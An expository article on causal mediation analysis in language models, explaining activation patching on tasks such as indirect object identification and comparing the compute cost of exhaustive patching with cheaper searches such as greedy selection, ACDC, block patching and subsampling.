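# Searching for causal mediators in neural networks: the cost of exhaustive patching and the accuracy of attribution patching

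## What does it mean to test a neuron or an attention head as a mediator?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of machine learning, try to explain what a neural network does by reverse engineering its internal computation. They often start by searching for the internal parts that cause a given behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. To test a part, they replace the value it computes, run the rest of the network from there, and measure how much the output changes. This is usually called activation patching, and a part through which the input's effect on the output passes is a mediator. Each test requires a run of the network, so testing many parts takes many runs. Attribution patching reduces the number of runs by estimating the same effects from gradients.

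### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. Between input and output, it keeps a vector for each token position, called the residual stream. This vector starts as the sum of an embedding of the token and an embedding of its position, and each layer reads it and adds its output to it.

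A layer contains several attention heads and one MLP (multi-layer perceptron). The heads move information between positions. At each position, a head forms a query vector, compares it with key vectors from that position and earlier ones, and turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one. It then mixes the value vectors from those positions according to the weights and adds the result to the stream. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, has 12 layers of 12 heads each, 144 in total. The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. Each output of the nonlinear function is the activation of one neuron. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field,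 uses "neuron" more broadly for any single coordinate of an activation vector.

Heads, neurons and whole layers are components, and a component at one token position is a node. The distinction matters because a head may be essential at the last word of a sentence but unimportant at the third.

The forward pass computes logits from tokens. The backward pass starts from one number computed from the output and works back through the layers, giving the gradient of that number with respect to every activation along the way. Training depends on the backward pass, but activation patching needs only forward passes.

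### From drug trials to language models

Before interventions became common, researchers often used probes, small classifiers trained to predict some property, such as the gender of a noun, from a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present but not whether the model uses it, which is the question mediation analysis addresses.

The framework comes from causal statistics. In 2001 Pearl, in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, considered a drug that gives some patients headaches. Those patients take aspirin, and the aspirin has its own effect on the disease. The drug therefore acts by two routes, and aspirin is the mediator of one of them. To isolate that route for a single patient, Pearl imagines withholding the drug and giving the patient exactly as much aspirin as he or she would have taken under treatment. Any change in the outcome is then due to the aspirin.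 With $x^*$ for no treatment, $x$ for treatment, $Z$ for the aspirin intake and $Y$ for the outcome, this natural indirect effect is

$$\text{NIE} = Y_{x^*,\,Z_x} - Y_{x^*}.$$

The first term is the outcome without the drug but with the aspirin intake that the drug would have produced, and the second is the outcome without either. The notation $\text{do}(X = x)$ means that the investigator sets $X$ to $x$, rather than selecting the cases in which $X$ happened to equal $x$.

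Pearl was building on the work of the epidemiologists Robins and Greenland, who had pointed out in 1992 that measuring such effects directly requires testing the same people both with and without the treatment, which is seldom possible. This is easy with a neural network, because a researcher can run the model on one prompt, run it on another, and then rerun the first with a single value changed, and nothing carries over between runs.

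Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, brought mediation analysis to language models to study gender bias. After "The nurse said that", a GPT-2 model assigned "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%, a ratio of he to she of about 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio was about 13.1. Here the change of word is the treatment. To test a neuron as a mediator, they kept "nurse" in the prompt, set the neuron to the value it takes on "man", and measured how much the ratio changed. They tested attention heads the same way, using each head's attention weights as the mediator. In GPT-2 small, intervening on 10 well-chosen heads had as large an effect as intervening on all 144. Findings like this make a search for mediators seem worthwhile, because there would be little to find if the effect were spread thinly over the whole network.

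### One activation patch, step by step

The standard test task is indirect object identification (IOI). Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Interpretability in the Wild*, with sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which the model should complete with "Mary". They scored the model by logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Across 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small averaged a logit difference of 3.56 and preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) also applies the task to GPT-2 small, partly because the answer is a single token and partly because earlier work offers an account of the mechanism to compare with.

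A patch needs two prompts. The base prompt is the one on which the model runs while a researcher intervenes, and the source prompt supplies the replacement activation. A convenient pair for IOI, which Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, also used, differs in one name:

- Base: "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" (answer: Mary)
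- Source: "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave the bag to" (answer: John)

The two have the same number of tokens, so every position in one lines up with a position in the other. One node we can test is head 9.9 (head 9 in layer 9, counting from zero) at the final position. Wang and colleagues identified this head as a "name mover", which attends to a name earlier in the sentence and copies it towards the output. The test goes as follows.

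1. Run the model on the source prompt and store the output vector of head 9.9 at the final position.
2. Run the model on the base prompt and record the logit difference, Mary minus John.
3. Run the model on the base prompt again. When the computation reaches head 9.9 at the final position, overwrite its output with the stored vector. Everything earlier stays as it was, and the model recomputes everything later.
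4. Read the new logit difference and subtract the one from step 2.

Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 on the base prompt and −3.5 on the source prompt, about what the published average would suggest, and the patched run gives 2.0, a value invented for illustration. The exact effect of the node is then 2.0 − 3.5 = −1.5. Zhang and Nanda divide this by the whole gap between the two prompts, here −7, which gives 0.21 on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the patch alone moved the output all the way to the source prompt's value. A score of 0.5 on this pair may mean only that the patch destroyed the information about names without supplying the other name, because that would bring the logit difference to around zero, halfway between 3.5 and −3.5.

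Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, write the same quantity in do-notation. With $n$ for the node, $\mathcal{M}$ for the model and $\mathcal{L}$ for the metric, the single number read from the output, it is

$$I(n) = \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}(x_{\text{base}} \mid \text{do}(n \leftarrow n(x_{\text{source}})))\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}(x_{\text{base}})\big).$$

This is Pearl's natural indirect effect, with the base prompt as the untreated state and the source prompt as the treatment. The patch is the change in the activation, $\delta = n(x_{\text{source}}) - n(x_{\text{base}})$. Some researchers, including Mueller and colleagues, subtract in the opposite order, so readers need to know the convention to interpret the sign. In practice researchers average over many prompt pairs, and Kramár and colleagues then take the absolute value because they care more about the size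 of a node's effect than its direction. The sign can still be informative. Wang and colleagues found two heads, 10.7 and 11.10, that work against the right answer, so patching them raises the logit difference. Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference to the probability of the right answer partly because such heads may not show up in the probability.

### What the source prompt controls

If a component's activation is the same on both prompts, patching it changes nothing, so its exact effect is zero however much the model depends on it. For example, the model presumably needs components that recognise English text to complete the IOI sentence, but patching between two English sentences will hardly detect them. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, treat this selectivity as the method's main advantage over deleting a component. For the prompt "The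 Colosseum is in", patching from a prompt about the Louvre picks out the components that handle the landmark, while patching from the same sentence in Italian picks out those that track the language.

IOI prompts can also be changed in different ways. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" changes which name is the indirect object, while changing it to "Alice" removes the repeated name and so also involves the heads that detect repetition. Wang and colleagues replaced all the names with three unrelated ones. An exact effect is therefore exact only for the pair of prompts, or the distribution of pairs, used to measure it.

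Zhang and Nanda measured how much this choice can matter by patching every head in GPT-2 small, averaging over 500 prompts. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. Swapping the names, with probability as the metric, detected one of the three name movers and three of the four "S-inhibition" heads, which steer the name movers away from the repeated name. Adding random noise instead to the embedding of the second occurrence of the repeated name (the second "John" in the example) detected none of the name movers and two of the S-inhibition heads. They suspect that noise pushes the model into states that don't occur on real text, and they recommend swapping tokens. They say both sets of results were still far from the complete mechanism that Wang and colleagues had described.

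### Breaking the answer and restoring it

Papers usually call the prompt on which the model shows the behaviour "clean" and the other "corrupted", but they differ on which one is the base. Wang and colleagues and Kramár and colleagues patch corrupted activations into the clean prompt, which is noising. Zhang and Nanda patch clean activations into the corrupted prompt, which is denoising. The difference is slight for the John and Mary pair, because both prompts have a right answer and either could count as clean. It matters more when the other prompt is "Alice gave the bag to", which does not single out one of the two names. Noising then tests whether a patch breaks the preference for Mary, and denoising tests whether a patch restores it.

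Noising and denoising answer different questions, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer fires when both words are present. Noising finds both components, since breaking either one ruins the answer. Denoising finds only the neuron, because its stored activation already reflects both words, while restoring the head on a prompt of random words doesn't help if "Peace" is still missing.

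When two parts can each do the job alone, the result is reversed. Denoising finds both, but noising finds neither because the untouched part still does the job. Something similar happens in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues knocked out its MLPs by replacing their activations with averages taken over the three-name prompts. The model still performed well without any single MLP other than the first, but it could not do the task when all the MLPs after the first were removed. A researcher who noised one MLP at a time could easily have concluded that the later ones were irrelevant.

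### From layers to learned directions

The coarsest mediator in common use is a layer, or the whole residual stream at one position. There are few of these, so testing them takes little compute, but the results are often uninformative. In the extreme case, patching the entire stream at the final token after the last layer just reproduces the source prompt's output. Heimersheim and Nanda still suggest starting with coarse mediators and then testing finer ones.

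Attention heads are finer units, and they have supported the most detailed accounts so far, such as Wang and colleagues' indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, which consists of 26 heads in seven classes. But a head's output is still a vector, and one head can serve several purposes. Neurons are finer still, since each contributes a single number.

One can also test an edge, the connection from one component to another. Patching a head changes what every later component receives from it, so a large effect does not show which route it took to the output. Wang and colleagues therefore developed path patching, which lets the replaced activation reach only a chosen receiver. They found the four S-inhibition heads by patching each head's contribution to only the name movers' queries. Ordinary patching of those heads could have shown that they matter, but not that they act by redirecting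 the name movers' attention.

Fine mediators are appealing because they could explain a behaviour as well as locate it. Neurons often don't provide that explanation, because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a neuron sensitive to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers. The leading explanation for polysemanticity is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. This works because few features are present at once. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that neurons in the first MLP layer of transformer language models are often extremely polysemantic. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes several neurons in a working language model that together represent the phrase "social security", though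 each also responds to many other things.

This creates two problems for anyone patching neurons. Even the exact effect of a neuron on one set of prompts may be little help in predicting what it does on other text, where its other triggers appear. And if a feature is spread over many neurons, each may have only a small effect, even when the feature as a whole determines the answer.

Many researchers have responded by testing weighted combinations of neurons, called directions, instead of single neurons. They hope that a well-chosen direction corresponds to one concept. But the weights in these combinations are not part of the model, and there are infinitely many possible directions, so no search can try them all. Researchers have to learn a finite set of directions first, often with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that they train to rebuild each activation vector from a few entries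 in a large dictionary of directions. They can then patch each direction in the dictionary much as they would patch a neuron, but the result depends on how well the autoencoder learned the dictionary as well as on the model under study.

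## How many interventions would an exhaustive search need?

Once a researcher has chosen a kind of mediator, the obvious way to find the important ones is to patch every candidate in turn and keep those with the largest effects. Mueller and colleagues call this exhaustive search and say it is the most common approach when the candidates form a finite list. In their view, it has the advantages of covering every candidate, scoring them using interventions where a probe uses correlations, and needing no prior hypothesis about how the model does the task.

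The drawback of an exhaustive search is the number of runs it needs, which depends on whether it tests mediators one at a time or in every possible set. Testing them one at a time takes a number of runs that grows linearly with the number of mediators, so it is practical for small models but difficult for large ones. If the search covers every set, the number of runs grows combinatorially, doubling with each added mediator, and the search is infeasible even for GPT-2 small.

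### One run for each mediator

For single nodes, the number of patched runs is

$$\text{runs} = \text{components} \times \text{token positions} \times \text{prompt pairs}.$$

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 36,864 MLP neurons (3,072 in each of 12 MLPs). Patching each head at all positions at once takes 144 runs, plus one unpatched run on each prompt. The John and Mary prompt has 14 tokens, so testing each position separately raises the count to 2,016 head nodes and 516,096 neuron nodes. The number also depends on what counts as a component. Kramár and colleagues treat a head's query, key, value and output as separate components, which would raise the 2,016 head nodes to 8,064.

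These counts are for one prompt pair, and averaging over many pairs multiplies them by the number of pairs. Kramár and colleagues cut the IOI task down to six names for one experiment, which still gave 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 pairs. Testing every neuron node of GPT-2 small on 120 pairs of 14-token prompts would take about 62 million runs. That is feasible because the model is tiny by current standards and each run takes little compute.

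It is much less feasible for a large model. Kramár and colleagues give the example of Chinchilla 70B, a 2022 DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, which has $2.7 \times 10^9$ neuron nodes on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. The architecture details in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) show where this number comes from. The model has 80 layers and a residual stream of 8,192 numbers, and each MLP is four times as wide as the stream, which makes 32,768 neurons per layer. So

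$$80 \times 32{,}768 \times 1{,}024 = 2{,}684{,}354{,}560.$$

Each run processes 1,024 tokens, so the whole sweep would put about $2.7 \times 10^{12}$ tokens through the model, roughly twice the $1.4 \times 10^{12}$ on which DeepMind trained it. A forward pass takes about a third as much computation per token as training, which also needs a backward pass. Sweeping the neurons on one prompt pair would therefore take around two-thirds of the computation used to train the model. A careful implementation could save perhaps three-quarters of that, because a patch can't change anything at earlier layers or positions, but the next prompt pair would take the same amount again.

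The computation required rises so steeply with model size because, as Mueller and colleagues point out, a larger model has more components to test and each test takes more computation. Chinchilla has about 71 times as many neurons as GPT-2 small and about 560 times as many parameters, so a neuron sweep on the same prompt would take roughly 40,000 times as much computation. A longer prompt also has more nodes and takes longer to run, so doubling its length roughly quadruples the computation for a sweep.

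An exhaustive search needs far fewer runs when the mediators are coarser. Chinchilla has 64 heads in each layer, or 5,120 in total, about one for every 500 neurons. Patching whole layers one position at a time would take 81,920 runs on the 1,024-token prompt, and patching each layer at all positions at once would take 80.

### Edges

Searching over edges gives still more detail, but there are many more edges to test. Every later component can read what a component adds to the residual stream, so the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components. Testing one edge is no harder than testing one node, and *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) uses the same procedure for both. But each edge needs its own run, and larger models have more edges and each run takes more compute. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated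 in language models?* (2025) gives this as the reason for estimating edge effects instead of testing every edge.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, treating each head and each MLP as one component and ignoring token positions. Most of these edges run from one head to another. There are 66 ways to choose an earlier and a later layer, 144 ways to choose a head from each, and three inputs to the later head (query, key and value), which gives 66 × 144 × 3 = 28,512 edges. The rest have an MLP, the token embedding or the output on at least one end.

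Other researchers draw the graph differently and get very different totals for the same model. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) counts only 2,041 edges in GPT-2 small, because it gives all the heads in a layer a single shared input, while the larger count gives them 36 separate ones. Even on this coarser graph, Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters, has 43,993 edges. The number of edges in a circuit therefore means little without the total number of edges in the graph.

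Separating token positions makes the list longer still. Because attention reaches back to every earlier position, the number of edges inside the heads grows roughly with the square of the prompt length. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) connect each head at one position to the same head at that position and every earlier one, using three edges per pair of positions (query, key and value). The 14-token prompt has 105 such pairs, so the 144 heads of GPT-2 small would have 105 × 3 × 144 = 45,360 of these edges, in addition to the edges between components.

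Edges between individual neurons would require even more interventions. Each of the 66 pairs of layers in GPT-2 small contributes $3{,}072^2$ edges, for a total of about $6.2 \times 10^8$ before separating them by position. Senthil Kumar and *Optimal ablation for interpretability* both avoid this by treating each MLP as one component, but this doesn't reveal what happens inside the MLP.

### Directions and learned features

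A network has a finite number of neurons, heads and edges, even if that number is large. But there are infinitely many directions in its activation space, because the weights that define a direction can take any value. With only two neurons, for example, a direction is an angle, and there is always another angle between any two.

Searching even a coarse grid of directions is infeasible, because the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. The residual stream of GPT-2 small has 768 coordinates, so even if each weight could only be +1 or −1, there would be $2^{768}$ directions to try, or about $10^{231}$. Mueller and colleagues consider the restriction to finite lists a harder problem for exhaustive search than the number of runs. That seems right, since a faster computer can get through a long list sooner but can never finish an infinite one.

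The dictionary of a sparse autoencoder makes the list finite again, so a researcher can search it exhaustively, though only over the directions that the autoencoder learned. The dictionary usually has many more entries than the layer has neurons, but few of them are active at once. When an entry is zero at a token position on both the base prompt and the source prompt, patching it there has no effect, so the researcher can skip that run. Kramár and colleagues give the example of some successful autoencoders that have 10 to 20 active entries per token position for a layer of 500 neurons. They estimate that this leaves 20 to 50 times fewer nodes to test than there are neurons.

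The real saving may be somewhat smaller, because those figures are for a single forward pass. A patch between two prompts also involves entries that are zero on the base prompt but active on the source prompt. If the two prompts activate entirely different entries, the number of runs doubles. For closely matched prompts such as the IOI pair, the overlap is presumably large.

It is also unclear how far the example carries over to large models. If the same reduction of 20 to 50 times applied to Chinchilla, its 2.7 billion neuron nodes would become about 54 to 134 million feature nodes, and patching each one would still require a great many runs of a 70-billion-parameter model. Kramár and colleagues leave open how sparse a dictionary for a model of that size can be while still reconstructing its activations tolerably well.

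### One run for each set

So far, this section has considered testing mediators one at a time. But a circuit is a set of nodes or edges that carry out a behaviour together, and a set can behave quite differently from its members. For example, some heads have little effect until others are disabled. Without assumptions about how the members combine, a search must test every possible set to be sure of finding the right one.

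Patching a set costs no more than patching one mediator, since a single run can overwrite 20 heads as easily as one. The trouble is entirely in the number of sets. With $N$ mediators there are

$$\frac{N(N-1)}{2} \text{ pairs}, \qquad \binom{N}{k} \text{ sets of size } k, \qquad 2^N \text{ sets in all.}$$

A model with $N$ mediators has $2^N$ possible sets of mediators, because each mediator is either in a set or out of it, which doubles the count. This total includes the empty set, which needs no patch. Doubling the number of mediators doubles the number of single tests and roughly quadruples the number of pairs, but it squares the number of sets.

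The table shows how many interventions an exhaustive search would need for GPT-2 small on one prompt pair, with each head or neuron patched at all positions at once. The speed of 1,000 runs a second is invented for illustration.

| What to test | Number of patched runs | Time at 1,000 runs a second |
|---|---|---|
| Every head | 144 | 0.1 seconds |
| Every neuron | 36,864 | 37 seconds |
| Every pair of heads | 10,296 | 10 seconds |
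| Every pair of neurons | about $6.8 \times 10^8$ | 8 days |
| Every set of exactly 20 heads | about $1.5 \times 10^{24}$ | $5 \times 10^{13}$ years |
| Every set of heads | $2^{144}$, about $2.2 \times 10^{43}$ | $7 \times 10^{32}$ years |

Testing every pair is feasible here, even for neurons, although neuron pairs would take 8 days for each prompt pair. Chinchilla's neuron nodes would form about $3.6 \times 10^{18}$ pairs. Searching sets larger than pairs soon becomes impractical. Knowing in advance that the circuit has exactly 20 heads would rule out almost all of the $2^{144}$ sets, but the search would still take thousands of times the age of the universe. Even a computer a million times faster would be too slow. The table omits sets of neurons because there are $2^{36,864}$ of them, a number with more than 11,000 digits.

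Sparse features have the same problem. If 20 features are active at each of 14 positions in one layer, there are 280 candidates, which can be tested one at a time in under a second at the same speed. But those candidates form $2^{280}$ possible sets, far more than the number of sets of heads.

Senthil Kumar's experiments show roughly where the practical limit on exhaustive search lies. He retrained models so that a behaviour ran through fewer edges, partly to make exhaustive tests possible. He then tested every subset of a circuit's edges, but only for circuits of up to 13 edges, which have at most $2^{13} = 8{,}192$ subsets. Nineteen circuits were small enough, and together they needed 5,952 tests. The circuits of matching accuracy that he found in the original models were much larger. Their median size was 416 edges, and even the smallest had 68 edges, which have about $3 \times 10^{20}$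 subsets.

Testing every pair of edges was practical only in some cases. A circuit of 13 edges has just 78 pairs, but testing every pair in the circuits from the original models would have taken a median of 55 times as many runs as in the retrained ones. He projected that it would finish within a day for only 15 of his 32 combinations of task and model. All these tests were limited to circuits that another method had already found, so they could show whether a circuit contained unnecessary edges but not whether a better circuit existed elsewhere in the model.

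The same limit affected work on the IOI circuit. Senthil Kumar notes that its discoverers wanted to check the completeness of the 26-head circuit against every subset of its heads, but found this infeasible and sampled subsets in three ways instead. There are about 67 million subsets of 26 heads. Running a small model that many times is feasible, but each subset needs an average over many prompts.

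Mueller and colleagues suggest that this rapid growth in the number of combinations may be why researchers have seldom extended exhaustive search to sets of neurons or heads. Researchers usually use greedy searches, which build up a set one member at a time, or top-$k$ selection, which takes the $k$ mediators with the highest individual scores. Mueller and colleagues think neither method fully solves the problem of assigning causal credit to groups. This limits their case for exhaustive search, because the exhaustive searches that are feasible in practice only test mediators individually.

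Top-$k$ selection considers only a small fraction of the possible sets of units. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides GPT-2 small into 168 units, the 144 heads plus two units for each MLP, and ranks them by a score that doesn't require patching. A circuit of size $k$ consists of the top $k$ units in the ranking. This gives one candidate set for each size, or 168 of the $2^{168}$ possible sets.

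*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that the effect of patching a set of components is the sum of their separate effects plus an interaction term for every subset with two or more members. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit therefore have 26 separate effects and 67,108,837 possible interactions. Many of these interactions may be close to zero, but the separate effects don't reveal which ones. Attribution patching can estimate all 26 separate effects, or all 2.7 billion in Chinchilla, from two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair. The number of passes therefore doesn't grow with the number of components, but an exhaustive search still has just as many sets to test.

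## How much can be saved while still using exact interventions?

A search using exact interventions can need far fewer runs than an exhaustive one. It can try only a few of the possible sets of nodes, using earlier results to choose the next set, or it can patch many nodes in a single run and look more closely only at the groups with a large effect. Both methods depend on assumptions about how effects combine, and can miss important mediators when those assumptions fail.

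### Building up a set of heads or neurons

Vig and colleagues (2020) used both top-$k$ and greedy selection to find small sets of heads that carry GPT-2's gender bias. Both methods begin by patching every head once, but greedy selection keeps only the best head. It then patches that head together with each of the others, adds the one that increases the joint effect most, and repeats. Choosing 10 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small this way takes 144 + 143 + … + 135 = 1,395 runs per prompt pair, while testing every set of 10 would take about $7.7 \times 10^{14}$ runs.

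The extra runs let greedy selection account for overlap between heads. If two heads have large separate effects but patching the second adds little once the first is patched, top-$k$ selection takes both, while greedy selection takes the first and then a head that adds more. But both methods can miss two heads that matter only when patched together, because each scores zero by itself.

Vig and colleagues cite a 1978 theorem about greedy selection. It guarantees that a greedily chosen set achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible value for a set of the same size, as long as adding a member never lowers the value and each member adds less as the set grows. Neither condition holds here, since some heads reduce the effect and the gains don't always shrink. The theorem therefore doesn't apply, though greedy selection may still work well in practice.

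The 10 heads that matched the effect of all 144 came mostly from the middle of the model, with the first six in layers 4 and 5. Across four sizes of GPT-2 and two sets of test sentences, Vig and colleagues needed only 4% to 8% of the heads. Many of the other heads reduced the effect while others increased it, so the figure for all 144 is a net total that a few strong heads can match.

Vig and colleagues treated each coordinate of the representation after the embedding and after each layer as a neuron, which gives 13 × 768 = 9,984 neurons in GPT-2 small. Patching about 4% of them, or roughly 400, matched the effect of patching them all. Finding 400 neurons greedily would have taken about 3.9 million runs per prompt pair, and the dataset had 2,873 sentences, so they used top-$k$ selection and enlarged the set 96 neurons at a time. Of the neurons needed to match the full effect, 57% were in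 the embedding and the first layer.

### Removing edges from the output backwards

Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC) works in the opposite direction, starting with the whole model and deleting edges. Conmy and colleagues introduced it in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), an overview, still presents it as a way to automate the manual search for circuits.

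ACDC usually measures the change in the output with Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The researcher chooses the prompts and a threshold $\tau$, and the algorithm proceeds as follows.

1. Run the model on the source prompts and store the activations. At this point the circuit contains every edge.
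2. Start at the output and take one edge that enters it. Replace what the edge carries with its source value, and keep every edge already deleted at its source value too.
3. Run the model on the base prompts and measure how far its output is from that of the untouched model. If replacing this edge has raised the divergence by less than $\tau$, delete the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.
4. Do the same for every other edge into the output, then move back one component at a time until no edges remain to test.

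If $G$ is the full model and $H$ the current circuit, ACDC deletes an edge $e$ when

$$D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H \setminus e) - D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau.$$

Each test therefore measures an edge's effect given all the deletions so far, while an exhaustive search over single edges patches each edge in an otherwise intact model.

ACDC needs about one test per edge, or up to 32,923 for GPT-2 small as Conmy and colleagues draw its graph. This is no fewer than testing every edge separately, but it avoids searching over $2^{32{,}923}$ sets of edges. ACDC can also skip some tests, because once it has deleted every edge leaving a component, nothing entering that component can reach the output. This may be why the running time varied so much. One run on the IOI task, with 50 prompts and without separating queries, keys and values, took 8 minutes on one GPU. Larger experiments that kept more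 than 10% of the edges sometimes took several hours.

Conmy and colleagues also tested ACDC on the "Greater-Than" task, in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. But the hand-made circuit had 262 edges, so either the other 194 were unnecessary or ACDC missed some of them. Across several such tasks, ACDC recovered known circuits about as well as the gradient-based methods they tried.

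The result depends heavily on the threshold. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on a four-layer model that predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation. With $\tau = 0.095$, ACDC kept 34 of the full graph's 1,377 edges, and the circuit's output had a KL divergence of 1.2 from the model's. With $\tau = 0.005$, it kept 258 edges and the divergence fell to 0.33. The algorithm can't determine which circuit is right, because that depends on how much accuracy a researcher will give up for a smaller circuit.

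The threshold also limits the damage from each deletion but not the total. The changes in divergence add up to the final divergence, so deleting 1,343 edges with $\tau = 0.095$ guarantees only that the final divergence stays below 1,343 × 0.095, or about 128. The actual divergence was 1.2, presumably because most deletions changed it very little.

The order of the tests matters when two edges carry the same information. ACDC can delete the first with little effect on the model's output because the second still carries that information. Deleting the second would then change the output much more, so ACDC keeps it. Testing them in the reverse order would keep the other edge instead, and either circuit would omit the model's backup. Conmy and colleagues tested later layers before earlier ones and, within a layer, higher-numbered heads before lower-numbered ones. They report one case in which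 the order affected the result.

The heads ACDC finds also depend on the metric. When Conmy and colleagues maximised the logit difference on the IOI task, ACDC failed to find heads 10.7 and 11.10 at any threshold, because deleting heads that work against the right answer increases that difference. With KL divergence, it found both at a threshold of 0.00398, but the 443-edge circuit also included heads such as 9.2 and 11.11 that the original study of the task had not documented.

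### Patching nodes in blocks

ACDC and greedy selection often patch many mediators at once, but each new run tests only one more. Kramár and colleagues compared attribution patching with methods that use a single run to test a whole group of nodes. These methods rely on the *node additivity assumption*, which is that the effect of patching a set of nodes $\eta$ is roughly the sum of their separate effects:

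$$I(\eta) \approx \sum_{n \in \eta} I(n).$$

Suppose there are 4,096 nodes, one of which has an effect of 1 while the others have none. Patching them one at a time takes up to 4,096 runs. Kramár and colleagues' Blocks method divides the nodes at random into groups of fixed size and patches each group together. With 64 blocks of 64 nodes, it takes 64 runs to find the block that has an effect and at most 64 more to find the node inside it, so at most 128 in total. Larger blocks leave more nodes to check in the chosen block, while smaller ones mean more blocks to test. For one important node, the best block size is the square root of the number of nodes, which here is 64.

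Their Hierarchical method puts small blocks inside larger ones, so it doesn't have to use a single block size. In the simplest version, it patches each half of the nodes, splits the half that has an effect, and repeats. Since $4{,}096 = 2^{12}$, it reaches a single node after 12 splits. Each split takes two runs, for a total of 24. When several groups have an effect, the method next splits the one with the largest absolute effect.

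These savings depend on important nodes being rare. The table gives the maximum number of runs needed to find all the important nodes on one prompt pair if no effects cancel.

| Method | One important node | 64 important nodes, one in each block | Every node important |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 4,096 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Blocks of 64 | 128 | 4,160 | 4,160 |
| Repeated halving | 24 | 894 | 8,190 |

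Real nodes also have small effects that can add up. If each of the 2,048 nodes in one half has an effect of 0.001, their combined effect is about 2, so the search would choose that half and miss a single node with an effect of 1 in the other. Smaller blocks reduce this problem but take more runs.

Effects in opposite directions are a more serious problem. Suppose two nodes have effects of +1 and −1 and the rest have none. If both are in the same block, patching it gives 1 − 1 = 0, the same result as for a block whose nodes have no effect. A search restricted to blocks with a large effect will miss both nodes. The additivity assumption holds exactly in this case, so it isn't enough to make grouping safe.

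With random blocks of 64, the two nodes share a block with probability 63/4,095, or about 1.5%. With repeated halving, they land in the same half about 50% of the time, and then neither half shows any effect. Repeated halving needs the fewest runs, but it is much more likely to miss this pair. Opposing effects also occur in real models, for example between the name movers and heads 10.7 and 11.10 in the IOI circuit.

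### Patching random sets

Kramár and colleagues' third grouped method, subsampling, avoids fixed groups by drawing a new random set for every run. Each node enters the set independently with probability $p$. After many runs, the estimated effect of a node is the mean effect of the sets that contain it minus the mean effect of the sets that do not:

$$\hat{I}(n) = \text{mean}\{I(\eta) : n \in \eta\} - \text{mean}\{I(\eta) : n \notin \eta\}.$$

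Every run contributes to the estimate for every node. The other nodes enter the sets equally often whether or not $n$ is present, so on average their separate effects cancel in the subtraction. This also solves the problem of the +1 and −1 nodes, because the −1 node lowers both means by $p$ and the +1 node's estimate therefore averages exactly 1.

If the effects don't add, the estimate is biased. Kramár and colleagues derive the bias for a model in which each pair of nodes has an interaction $\sigma_{nn'}$, the amount by which their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Interactions between two other nodes cancel just as their separate effects do. But an interaction with $n$ contributes only to the first mean, and only when the other node is also in the set, which happens with probability $p$. Hence

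$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{I}(n)] = I(n) + p \sum_{n' \neq n} \sigma_{nn'}.$$

Suppose a node with an effect of 1 overlaps with 100 others, and its interaction with each is −0.05. The interactions add up to −5. With $p = 0.01$ the estimate averages 0.95, close to the true effect, but with $p = 0.5$ it averages −1.5, which has the wrong sign.

A small $p$ keeps the bias low, but then few sets contain any given node. With $p = 0.01$ and 10,000 runs, each node appears in about 100 sets. If the measured effect has a standard deviation of 0.5 from run to run, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.05, which is small enough to detect an effect of 1 but not one of 0.05. In this invented example, subsampling on one prompt pair would take more runs than patching all 4,096 nodes separately.

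### How nearly effects add

Vig and colleagues provide some early evidence about additivity by comparing the effect of patching everything at once with the sum of the separate effects. For heads, the two differed by 0.7% to 11.3% across five sizes of GPT-2. For neurons, the difference was much larger. In GPT-2 small, the separate effects added up to 4.0, while patching all the neurons together had an effect of 112.3.

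Part of that gap probably comes from the metric. Vig and colleagues measured the proportional change in a ratio of two probabilities, and changes in a ratio can multiply. If each of 100 neurons raised the ratio by 4%, their separate effects would sum to 4, but together they would multiply the ratio by $1.04^{100}$, or about 50, which is an effect of about 49. The logit difference is the logarithm of such a ratio, so the same 100 effects would add exactly on that metric.

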